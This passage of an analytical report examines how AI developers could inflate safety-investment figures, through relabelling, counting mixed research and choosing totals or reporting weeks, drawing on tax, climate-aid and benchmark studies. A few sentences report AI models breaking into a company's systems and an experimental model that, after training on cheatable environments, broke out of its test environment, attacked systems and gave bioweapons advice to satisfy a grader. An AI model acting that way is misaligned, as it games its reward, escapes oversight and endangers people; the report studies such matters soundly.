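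OpenAI also has to spend some of this money to continue building the models. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. No law made the company adopt the rule, so it deserves some credit for the expense. But it also had commercial reasons for the spending, since its models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another such attack could be very expensive.

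Neither OpenAI's estimate nor Anthropic's figure of 150 engineers is evidence of gaming by itself. Each company described the work and stated what its number covered, and neither presented the number as a measure of its total investment in safety.

### The reply that safety is everyone's job

A stronger sign of relabelling would be a developer renaming a product team as a safety team, or merging its safety researchers with its trust and safety team and reporting the combined total. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of its changes in 2026 contains a firm case of this. The Next Web mentions departures from OpenAI's safety teams, but departures don't show that a team was renamed.

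Developers can reply that a narrow definition is the misleading one, because safety work is spread across many teams, and security and monitoring reduce serious risks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reflects this view. It lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as areas where the company needs to improve quickly, and says that many of its goals require departments to work together.

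The incidents of 2026 support the reply. Anthropic attributes its own incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, so a figure restricted to alignment research would leave out work on one of the causes. The company also has experimental evidence that routine quality control matters. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that had let models cheat or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better in the cybersecurity simulations.

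If that result holds in real use, the engineers who find and repair faulty training environments help prevent dangerous behaviour, even if they aren't called safety researchers. But Anthropic ran the experiment itself and trained the model on a high concentration of bad environments. The experiment shows what can go wrong without quality control, without measuring how much risk the company's actual repairs removed. Anthropic says only that it suspects the repairs prevented more severe incidents.

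Department names are a poor guide to how much work addresses catastrophic risk. A recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, sought machine learning engineers to work against severe misuse and pointed readers to other openings in the company's Safeguards department. One of Anthropic's published lists of its safety practices covers fraud and incitement to violence as well as research on AI systems that do AI research autonomously. An accurate count of work on catastrophic risk would include some of this work and exclude the rest as ordinary trust and safety.

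The reply that safety is part of everyone's job does not justify counting whole departments, because the same argument would allow a developer to report that 100% of its staff work on safety. Counting working time would be more reasonable. Suppose the 250 additional people in the table spend an average of 10% of their time on catastrophic risk. That equals 25 full-time staff and raises the company's share from 5% to 7.5%. The company would be right that 5% is too low, but it would still have no basis for reporting 30%.

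Developers that make this argument could support it by estimating those hours. They could also point to work they did only because of the danger. Anthropic's decision to halt most new features is some evidence of that kind. A general statement that safety is embedded everywhere is much weaker evidence.

### Relabelling for a tax cut

Tax records from China show how much relabelling can occur when a company's tax rate depends on a category of spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that lowers a firm's corporate tax rate to 15% if it spends enough on research and development. The standard rate from 2008 was 25%. To qualify, small firms had to spend at least 6% of sales on R&D, medium-sized firms 4% and large firms 3%. Firms just below their threshold got no tax cut, so reporting slightly more R&D could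 save them a lot of money.

Chen and colleagues had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. About 8% of these firms reported any R&D. Far more firms than expected reported R&D at or just above the threshold. This bunching occurred at 6% only among small firms, at 4% only among medium-sized firms and at 3% only among large ones. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low taxes before 2008, showed no clear bunching until a reform that year removed their advantage. They then bunched at 3% as well. This pattern is hard to explain without the tax cut.

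Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the firms too far from a threshold to respond, and used it to estimate how much R&D the others would have reported without the programme. In 2011, average reported R&D in the affected range exceeded this estimate by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium-sized firms and 10% for small firms.

Firms that bunch at the threshold could have reached it by doing more research rather than by relabelling other costs. Chinese accounting rules place R&D among administrative expenses, together with office salaries, business travel and office equipment. If firms were moving such costs into R&D, their other administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold. They dropped by 0.8% of sales among large firms, about a quarter of the R&D those firms needed to qualify, by 1.3% among medium-sized firms and by 1.4% among small ones. Firms showed no similar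 drop at the thresholds that applied to other sizes of firm, and no sign of having understated their sales to raise their ratio of R&D to sales.

Some of the drop could have legitimate causes. A firm might have cut its office costs to pay for research, or looked more carefully at its accounts and found real R&D it had failed to report. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop had such causes, and most of their estimates hardly changed.

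They then fitted a model of firms' decisions to the data on large firms, and estimated that on average 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Firms relabelled more when they had poor opportunities for real research and when the rewards were larger. In a simulation with a 6% threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

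The 24.2% is the relabelled share of all the R&D that these firms reported, not of the increase. Real R&D also rose, by 16.4% at the median firm that responded to the programme. If a firm with this increase and the average relabelled share now reported R&D of 100, about 24 would be relabelled and 76 would be real, up from 65 without the programme. Relabelling would then account for roughly 70% of the 35-point rise in reported R&D. This is only a rough illustration because it combines an average with a median. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in the working paper that preceded the article, used a different method and attributed about 30% of the increase to relabelling. The relabelled share of the increase is thus much less certain than the share of the total, although an outsider would need it to judge whether a rising figure reflected more work.

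A rule that rewarded AI developers for reaching a set safety share would resemble the Chinese programme. It would also tie a benefit to a ratio, and firms would have many closely related ordinary costs that they could relabel as safety spending. A developer with few promising safety experiments might be especially tempted to do this, like the Chinese firms with poor research opportunities.

The size of the effect in China does not carry over to AI developers. They currently get no tax cut for a high safety share, which should make relabelling less attractive than it was in China. But it should also be easier, because no outside auditor has to approve a developer's definition of safety, whereas Chinese firms had to pass a special audit to enter the programme. There are also too few large AI developers for anyone to detect bunching, and they don't publish the neighbouring cost categories in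 which a suspicious drop would appear.

### Aid that donors marked as climate aid

Governments that give foreign aid are in a position closer to that of AI developers today, because they gain public approval from a flattering label rather than a lower tax bill. Since 1998, donor governments have had a common marker for aid projects that help limit greenhouse gas emissions, and they decide for themselves which projects get it.

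Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked the marker against project descriptions, using keyword searches and hand-coding to classify 636,962 projects by 21 donors between 1995 and 2008. Of the 10,414 projects the donors had marked as relevant to climate change, 4,321 (41%) clearly were, 3,226 (31%) clearly were not, and 2,867 had descriptions with too little detail to tell. The marked projects included a film festival, tobacco control and a Belgian project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

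Those percentages use a generous definition. At the time, the marker officially covered only efforts to limit climate change, but Michaelowa and Michaelowa also accepted projects that helped people adapt to it. Under the official definition, only 2,798 of the marked projects (27%) qualified. An error in the guidance contributed to the mislabeling, since one official explanation of the marker mentioned adaptation where it should have mentioned emissions.

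Donors also failed to mark thousands of projects that would have made them look good. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 12,238 unmarked projects with some relevance to climate change. Most concerned adaptation, so donors who followed the definition were right to leave them out, but 3,254 aimed to limit emissions, which is more than the number of such projects donors had marked. A government intent only on inflating its climate aid would be unlikely to overlook so many, so carelessness and confusion must explain much of the error.

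Misunderstanding and carelessness do not seem to explain all the errors. In a 2011 study in *World Development*, Michaelowa and Michaelowa tested whether, after accounting for the projects' actual content, donors' use of the marker also depended on politics, such as how much voters cared about the environment. They concluded that political factors systematically influenced the coding, alongside misunderstanding and a lack of care. A statistical pattern across 21 governments cannot show that any particular official mislabelled a project on purpose. The researchers' recoding must also contain errors, because they had to assess a huge number of projects in little time.

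Donors agreed on a separate marker for adaptation in 2010, but it did not solve the problem. In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues re-evaluated all 5,200 projects that donors had reported under the marker for 2012. They concluded that without independent quality control the data were "almost entirely unreliable".

The aid studies suggest that labels can be badly wrong even when no money depends directly on them, and that bad labels are therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Their percentages can't be used to estimate the error in an AI developer's figure, because they count projects rather than money and describe thousands of separate decisions by officials who were often not climate experts. An AI developer makes far fewer decisions about what to count as safety, and one decision about a large department could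 change its safety share more than many small mistakes. Researchers could recheck the aid projects because donors had supplied descriptions of most of them. An AI developer would have to publish similar descriptions of its teams and computing jobs to make the same check possible.

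## Counting capabilities research as safety research

An outsider can usually tell from a job description that a fraud team does not study alignment. Work inside the research department is much harder to classify, because the same experiment often makes a model both safer and more capable. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a review for the think tank IAPS, states that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research.

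### Research that serves both ends

Training from human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, and it makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users or explain how to commit a crime. But it also turns a system that continues a text into one that responds to a request, which is what customers pay for. Delaney and colleagues consider this usefulness the largest benefit of such methods.

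Interpretability research could reveal that a model is deceiving its users. Understanding a model's workings can also help engineers build a better one, although Delaney and colleagues expect this commercial benefit to be indirect and hard to predict.

Research on oversight of AI by AI uses one model to help people judge another model's work when they can't fully check it themselves. The first model might grade answers against written principles, for example, or argue against the other model in front of a human judge. A developer that wants a model to outperform human experts needs the same kind of feedback, because human graders will eventually miss the model's errors.

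Robustness research is meant to make a model behave acceptably when its input is unusual or hostile. A robust model is harder to trick into helping with a weapon, and a company can also sell it for use in surgery or driving. However, the extra caution sometimes lowers the model's best performance.

The capability externality of a safety project is the gain in capabilities it produces as a by-product. Economists use "externality" for an effect on people outside a transaction. A developer keeps the revenue from a more capable model, while everyone else bears part of any added risk.

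Suppose a developer has a model solve maths problems, trains a second, weaker model to find mistakes in the solutions, and rewards the first model for solutions in which the second finds none. Safety researchers learn whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, and the developer gets a model to sell that is better at maths. The experiment uses 1,000 of the 20,000 units of compute that the developer spends on research and training, and undisputed safety work uses another 1,000. The developer's safety share is 5% if it counts the experiment as capabilities research and 10% if it counts it as safety research. An auditor with every job log could not call either classification false. Anthropic's rule would give 5%, because it counts compute as capabilities work when the compute serves both purposes equally.

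### How closely safety scores follow capabilities

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of how far safety and capability overlap, using benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score models. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" first gives each model a single capabilities score. It takes the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescales each test's results to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most across the models. This score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the results. Among the listed examples, it ranges from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for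 a large Mixtral model.

Next, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, turned round where necessary so that a higher result always meant a safer model. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
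|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Copes with questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate science questions (used in oversight research) | 0.78 |
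| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resists attack text found by an algorithm | −0.28 |
| TAP | Resists attack prompts written by another model | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
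| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capabilities. Many scores correlated about as strongly with the computing power used to train the model, at 0.92 for QuALITY and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. A developer could therefore improve its results on several safety benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

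The paper judges what counts as a high correlation by comparison with ordinary capability tests, which have an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. This comparison favors the paper's argument a little, because a combined capability score is less noisy than a single test. If the combined score accounts for 71% of the variation, a typical capability test has a correlation of roughly 0.84 with it. By this standard, QuALITY is indistinguishable from a capability test and TruthfulQA is nearly so, but Chatbot Arena also measures something other than general capability.

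A benchmark's formula can matter more than its subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, adds the model's calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 60% sure gets 0.24 for the second term (0.6 × 0.4), and one that is always 90% sure gets 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

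Ren and colleagues accuse one developer, Google DeepMind, of misusing BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ contains ambiguous questions and a comparison set in which the text gives the answer. Scores on the comparison set had a correlation of 0.77 with capabilities, but Ren and colleagues report that the company cited them as a measure of safety, and call this a mistake. Because the accusation concerns a test result rather than money, staff or compute, it is not evidence that the company misreported its investment.

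### Why capability gains pass as safety work

Ren and colleagues suggest three processes behind safetywashing. The first is safety by association, in which people accept research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. The second is public relations, in which companies under pressure report safety scores that rise with capability to look responsible. The third is competition for grants, which tempts researchers to describe capabilities work in terms of safety. Ren and colleagues assert these processes from their knowledge of the field and do not measure how common each one is.

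Safety by association is the most likely of the three to distort a published investment figure, and it can do so without anyone intending it. A developer that reports its safety team's budget will count everything the team does as safety spending. If the team gradually moves from studying oversight to improving mathematical reasoning, the reported sum stays the same while less of it goes to safety. Ren and colleagues think the vocabulary has already shifted this way, with "scalable oversight" increasingly used for methods that improve mathematics performance.

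A safety gain still has value when it comes with a capability gain. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug is better off with a truthful answer, whether the developer achieved it through safety research or a larger training run. Developers also have more reason to adopt a safety technique that improves their product. If they funded only techniques with no commercial benefit, they might leave the results unused.

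Ren and colleagues reply that if a safety problem disappears as models improve, researchers should work on problems that will remain. This reply is strong for investment figures, because readers who ask what a developer spends on safety usually want to know what it does beyond ordinary development. Ren and colleagues also warn that a more capable model can be both more truthful and more dangerous, as the results for weapons knowledge suggest.

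The correlations Ren and colleagues found between safety benchmark scores and capabilities cannot establish why a safety score rose. Companies that train the largest models may also work hardest on making them safe, in which case safety scores would rise with capabilities even if safety research had produced the gains. This explanation is less plausible for some benchmarks, because their scores also correlated with capabilities among base models, which have not yet had the training that makes a chatbot helpful and harmless. Among those models, the correlation was 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench.

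An oversight team might use QuALITY because it needs difficult questions, and learn something about supervision that the benchmark score does not capture. The 0.89 figure is a reason to doubt claims of safety progress based on QuALITY scores, but nobody can use it to divide that team's budget between safety and capabilities research.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the whole study on models from 2025 and 2026, but Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked a similar question about AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining a general knowledge test with GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a benchmark for safety research.

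Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe, could look like a test of capability or of something else, depending on the scoring formula. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records the model correctly calls safe, correlated at only 0.16. The benchmark's headline score had a different flaw, because a program that called every record unsafe would have scored 0.69 and beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

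Results also changed with the choice of models. Among 21 models, more capable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. In an expanded set of 40, the correlation was −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, rose from 0.08 on 21 models to 0.34 on 41. Neither change was statistically clear. An early correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, based on seven models, disappeared when Wang and colleagues had results for 18.

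This partly supports Ren and colleagues, since some safety scores still follow capability closely, but it casts doubt on any permanent list of "real" safety benchmarks. However, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks and noted preliminary evidence from several that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that a more capable model can rightly score worse on safety. For example, a newer model may deserve a worse score than GPT-2, an early and weak model, because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't.

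### Counting papers

Research that serves both safety and capabilities also makes it hard to count a developer's safety papers. Delaney and colleagues reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. To be included, a paper had to be on a company's website or have a first author who worked for the company. It also had to be potentially useful for building AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, which the reviewers judged mostly from titles and abstracts. They put each paper under the single approach that fitted best.

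Researchers sorted 80 papers into nine approaches. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The other 11 covered honesty, power-seeking, removing dangerous knowledge, designs that are safe from the start, and small models built to misbehave. Three quarters of the papers fell under the first three approaches, where safety work often also advances capabilities. A reader who rejected all three would be left with 20 papers. That would be too harsh on many of the rejected papers, but it shows how much the total depends on how mixed work is counted.

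The count also depends on the search method. A September 2024 version of the review included only 61 papers for the same companies and months. The period had already ended by then, so the extra 19 papers in the corrected version came from a change in the review, not from new research.

In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post about the *IAPS* (2024) review, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy objected that the review missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. He also thought its human feedback category was very broad. One of the reviewers replied that the missing papers had no search keyword in their titles and no link on the company's website. The review did count some of Anthropic's informal research updates, because Anthropic's website called them papers, but it excluded blog posts by Conmy's team that he considered just as substantial. A company could exploit such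 a rule by changing the labels on its website, though nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the word for that reason.

A looser definition gives a much larger number. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts 383 "safety and reliability" papers from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025, including policy research and work on the reliability of AI products already in use. Part of the difference comes from the longer period and the addition of Meta and Microsoft. Stein-Perlman's stricter *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* includes only research relevant to existential risk and mostly leaves out collaborations with outsiders. He had hoped to have researchers score the papers for quality but gave up for the time being, largely because he expected trouble finding scorers.

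Authorship rules can change how companies rank. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind led 42 of them but had at least one author on 107. Under the broader rule of at least one author, OpenAI had 74 papers and Anthropic had 51. Anthropic ranks first instead of last in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Arb Research selected notable work rather than counting everything, so neither ranking is simply wrong. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyzes 69,290 papers from ten conferences by conference rather than by company, so it cannot settle the ranking.

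None of these counts include unpublished work. A company may keep a defence secret so that attackers can't study it, or withhold a method that would help competitors build better models. It may also not want the trouble of writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies published less AI research of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which may have held work back for competitive reasons. A developer's count of safety papers could therefore fall while its safety research grew.

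### Three ways to classify mixed work

A developer reporting the share of its spending that goes to safety would need a rule for projects that involve both safety and capabilities. It could classify each project by the researchers' main purpose, or divide the project's cost by the share of effort that went to safety. The strictest rule would count a project as capabilities research if it had any effect on capabilities. The ten invented projects below each cost the same and together make up the developer's entire research budget.

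| Project | Main purpose | Effort on safety | Any capability gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove knowledge of biological weapons | Safety | 100% | No |
| Train a model to resist jailbreaks | Safety | 100% | No |
| Build a small deceptive model to study | Safety | 100% | No |
| Find signs of deception inside a model | Safety | 60% | Yes |
| Give a model web tools to test it for dangerous skills | Safety | 50% | Yes |
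| Train one model to criticise another's proofs | Safety | 40% | Yes |
| Train a chatbot on human ratings | Capabilities | 30% | Yes |
| Make a model reliable enough for hospitals | Capabilities | 20% | Yes |
| Train a larger model | Capabilities | 0% | Yes |
| Speed up the training software | Capabilities | 0% | Yes |

The developer reports 60% if it classifies projects by purpose, because six of the ten are then safety research. It reports 50% if it counts by effort, and 30% under the strict test, which only the first three projects pass. It could also assign each whole project to safety or capabilities, whichever took more effort, and count ties as capabilities, as Anthropic does. It would then count the first four projects as safety research and report 40%.

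The purpose rule takes little effort to apply, since a project proposal normally states an aim, but it is also the easiest rule to game. If the chatbot team rewrote its proposal to say it was aligning the model with human values, the safety share would rise from 60% to 70% with no change in the work. The team might even believe the new description, so a proposal written before anyone asked for the figure is better evidence than one written afterwards.

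Dividing projects by effort works fairly well for staff time, because a researcher can estimate how many days she spent on each aim, but less well for compute. A training run that makes a chatbot both more polite and more useful can't be separated into a part for each aim, so any division of its cost is a convention. Small errors also add up. If the staff on each of the five mixed projects overstated the safety part by 10 percentage points, the total would rise from 50% to 55%, and an auditor would have trouble proving any single estimate wrong.

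The strict rule leaves the least room for inflating the share, but it could discourage good research. A developer that wanted a high figure would have reason to drop the project on criticising proofs and build another small deceptive model, even if the proofs project were more likely to prevent a disaster. Its researchers would also have reason not to look for capability effects. Some effects appear only years later, as they did with training from human feedback, and the developer would then have to revise its old figures or leave them wrong.

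None of the rules measures the size of a capability externality. The project on criticising proofs might improve a model's mathematics slightly or enormously, and its entry would be the same either way. Assessing the project's effect on overall risk would mean comparing that gain with the gain in safety, which requires its results as well as its cost. The large developers have not published project lists with costs, so outsiders cannot calculate how much their shares would change under another rule, or tell whether any developer has relabelled capabilities research as safety research.

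## Choosing the denominator and the reporting week

Two developers with identical records could classify every project the same way and still publish different safety shares, because each also chooses which compute to count in the total and which days to report. A developer can make both choices to its own advantage without stating anything false.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic published its safety share on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying that it measures compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can check the log of a computing job, but a month of a researcher's thinking may leave very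 little to check.

The company measured how it used all its computing resources between 13 and 20 July, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Safety work used about 6% of that week's compute for AI R&D, and about 12% of the compute for AI R&D carried out by AI agents.

The two percentages together limit how much of the compute AI-driven work could have used. If AI-driven work used a fraction a of all R&D compute and safety took x% of the rest, then 12a + x(1 − a) = 6. Safety took 4% of the rest if AI-driven work used a quarter of the compute, and none if it used half, so AI-driven work cannot have used much more than half. The share of safety compute that went to AI-driven work was also about twice the share of all R&D compute that did.

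Soni reported that Anthropic called its estimates conservative because it did not count evenly balanced projects as safety work, but it is unclear how much this rule lowers the share. If such projects used 2% of the R&D compute, counting them would have raised the share from 6% to 8%, and if they used 10%, to 16%. Projects that lean towards safety can instead inflate the share. If Anthropic counted the whole of such a project as safety work, some of the compute in the 6% also made its models more capable. "Conservative" fairly describes how the company treated ties, but a stricter rule could still produce a lower figure.

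IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, highlights Anthropic's caveat that compute cannot represent its whole safety effort. A hypothetical research budget of 100, of which 70 pays for compute and 30 for staff, shows how much this could matter. Safety uses 6% of the compute, or 4.2. If safety researchers account for 20% of staff costs, they add 6, and safety's share of the budget is 10.2%. If they account for 3%, they add 0.9, and the share is 5.1%.

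### How reporters changed the figures

Soni, Business Today and Globes kept the two totals separate, but Ghaffary and Scripps News combined the shares into one figure, 6 to 12% for "safety monitoring".

Outside estimates of Anthropic's spending give a rough idea of the size of this error. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025. By that estimate, 6% of R&D compute costs about $250 million, or 3.6% of the combined total. A reader who applied the 6 to 12% range to the combined total would get $410 million to $820 million.

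These figures are only illustrations, because they apply a share from July 2026 to spending from the year before. The true share of all compute in July may well have been below 3.6%, because customers were probably using a larger part of Anthropic's compute than a year earlier. The Indian Express reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs nearly quadrupled.

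A different error appeared more than five weeks after the disclosure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave the 6% correctly but reported that AI-driven research "made up about 12%" of AI R&D compute. This presents a measure of safety work as a measure of automation and makes the two numbers look like shares of the same total, which a reader might compare or even add together.

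These versions could have circulated without any gaming by Anthropic, and not all of the errors flattered the company. "Safety monitoring", for example, makes the work sound narrower than it was. Three outlets understood the figures, so it was possible to follow Anthropic's wording. But a reporter with room for one sentence can easily leave out a percentage's denominator. A developer that wanted to mislead could therefore publish a high share of a small total, define the total properly in the text, and rely on the press to drop the definition.

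### One set of records, several shares

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November, give an invented compute disclosure as part of a proposal for verifying a slowdown in AI development. Their imaginary company divides all its compute as follows:

- 19% serves customers
- 2% serves customers in a way that also feeds back into training
- 4% runs safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse
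- 64% goes to capabilities R&D
- 4% goes to other R&D, with minimal effects on capabilities
- 7% is idle

The example has no line for safety research. The nearest is the 4% for other R&D, which could in principle include research unrelated to either safety or capabilities. If all of it is safety work, the company could choose among at least six shares:

| Work counted as safety | Total | Calculation | Safety share |
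|---|---|---|---|
| Other R&D | All compute | 4/100 | 4.0% |
| Other R&D | All compute in use | 4/93 | 4.3% |
| Other R&D | R&D and customer use fed back into training | 4/70 | 5.7% |
| Other R&D | R&D | 4/68 | 5.9% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8/100 | 8.0% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | R&D and classifiers | 8/72 | 11.1% |

The highest share is almost three times the lowest, although every chip does the same work in each row. The 11.1% figure is calculated correctly, with the classifiers included in both the numerator and the denominator. A careless company that added them only to the numerator would get 8/68, or 11.8%.

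The best figure depends on what the reader wants to know. The 5.9% shows how a company divides its research effort, because it leaves out the cost of serving customers, which is not research. The 4% is better for comparing safety work with the whole scale of the business. The 11.1% includes the classifiers, so it is useful to a reader interested in protection of every kind. But the cost of classifiers grows with customer use, much as OpenAI's monitoring cost grows with the work it monitors, so a company that reported this figure could raise its safety share by selling more.

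The 5.9% is close to Anthropic's figure, but the match is coincidental and isn't evidence about Anthropic, because Dean and Larsen's numbers are illustrative and they classify research differently. They count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, which is stricter than Anthropic's rule on ties, so the same job logs would probably give a lower share under their rule.

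Internal use of AI makes the choice of total harder. Many of Anthropic's employees now have AI agents that use compute to write code, run experiments or help with sales. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus, that the value of this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Anthropic calculated that value at the prices it charges customers, so it doesn't measure the chips used. Still, after such rapid growth, including or excluding some internal agents could noticeably change the R&D total. The total should clearly include an agent that writes code for a training run and exclude one that drafts sales emails, but an agent that maintains software for both researchers and product teams could be counted either way.

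### When the total changes

A safety share can also change because of what happens elsewhere in the company. In a second version of Dean and Larsen's example, the company has slowed its capabilities work. Capabilities research now takes 20% of all compute, down from 66% (which includes the customer use that feeds back into training). Serving customers takes 51%. If the other R&D stayed at 4%, its share of research compute would rise from 5.7% to almost 17%, even though safety researchers would have no more chips than before.

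That rise would be somewhat informative, because someone who fears rapid capabilities progress would welcome the shift behind it. But a company could produce the same rise by moving chips to customers only because they paid well. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. A higher safety share during a slowdown could therefore reflect less capabilities research, more safety research, or both, and readers would need the underlying amounts to tell which.

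Growth has the opposite effect. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Suppose a developer's R&D compute also quadruples in a year, from 100 units to 400, while its safety compute triples from 6 units to 18. Its safety share falls from 6% to 4.5%, even though its safety researchers have 12 more units of compute. To keep the share at 6%, the developer would have to increase safety compute by about 41% every quarter.

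A developer could publish its safety investment as a share when the share is rising and as an absolute amount when the share is falling. Both numbers would be true, but choosing whichever looked better each year would be window-dressing. Publishing both every time would prevent this.

### Why one week is weak evidence

Developers train their largest models in runs that can occupy many chips for weeks. In a hypothetical example, safety research uses 5 units of compute every week, while capabilities research uses 95 units a week during a large run and 45 the week after. Safety's share of compute rises from 5% during the run to 10% the week after, even though safety research uses the same amount.

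Averaging over several weeks still leaves a choice of method. Over three weeks of the run plus the quiet week, safety uses 20 of 350 units, or 5.7%. The average of the four weekly percentages is 6.25%, because this method gives the quiet week as much weight as a busy one. The first calculation is better for a reader who wants to know where the compute went.

Real shares may vary much less, because a company short of chips will quickly find other uses for those freed by a finished run. No large developer has published a series of weekly shares, so the 6% could be typical of Anthropic's year or unusually high or low. The company had moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security in the spring, so a week in May might have given a different result from one in July.

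A developer could exploit the variation in two ways. It could look back over several weeks and publish the best one. If weekly shares were independent and normally distributed around 6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the highest of 26 weeks would be about 9% on average. The gain would be smaller in practice because neighbouring weeks resemble each other. The developer could instead choose the week in advance and have its safety team save large experiments for it. The compute and experiments would be real, but the weeks on either side would contain less safety work.

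There is no evidence that Anthropic did either. It published the figure about two months after the week ended, so it could have compared weeks first, but a company looking for a flattering number would be unlikely to adopt a rule on ties that lowers it. In the same post, Anthropic reported on more than a billion decisions its agents made during all of August, which suggests that it can measure some things for longer than a week. Classifying compute may take more labour than counting blocked actions.

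Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. Data from a second week would help, especially if the company fixed the dates beforehand and kept its definitions the same, but two weeks could still differ because of the training schedule. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that covers the whole period since the last one. No week would then go unreported, and a developer that moved safety experiments from one period to the next would raise one period's share only by lowering the other's.

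### Banks that shrink for a day

Bank regulators have much better data on how companies behave around a known reporting date. They set a minimum for a bank's leverage ratio, which is its capital divided by its total exposures, roughly everything it has lent or invested. A higher ratio means the bank can absorb larger losses for its size.

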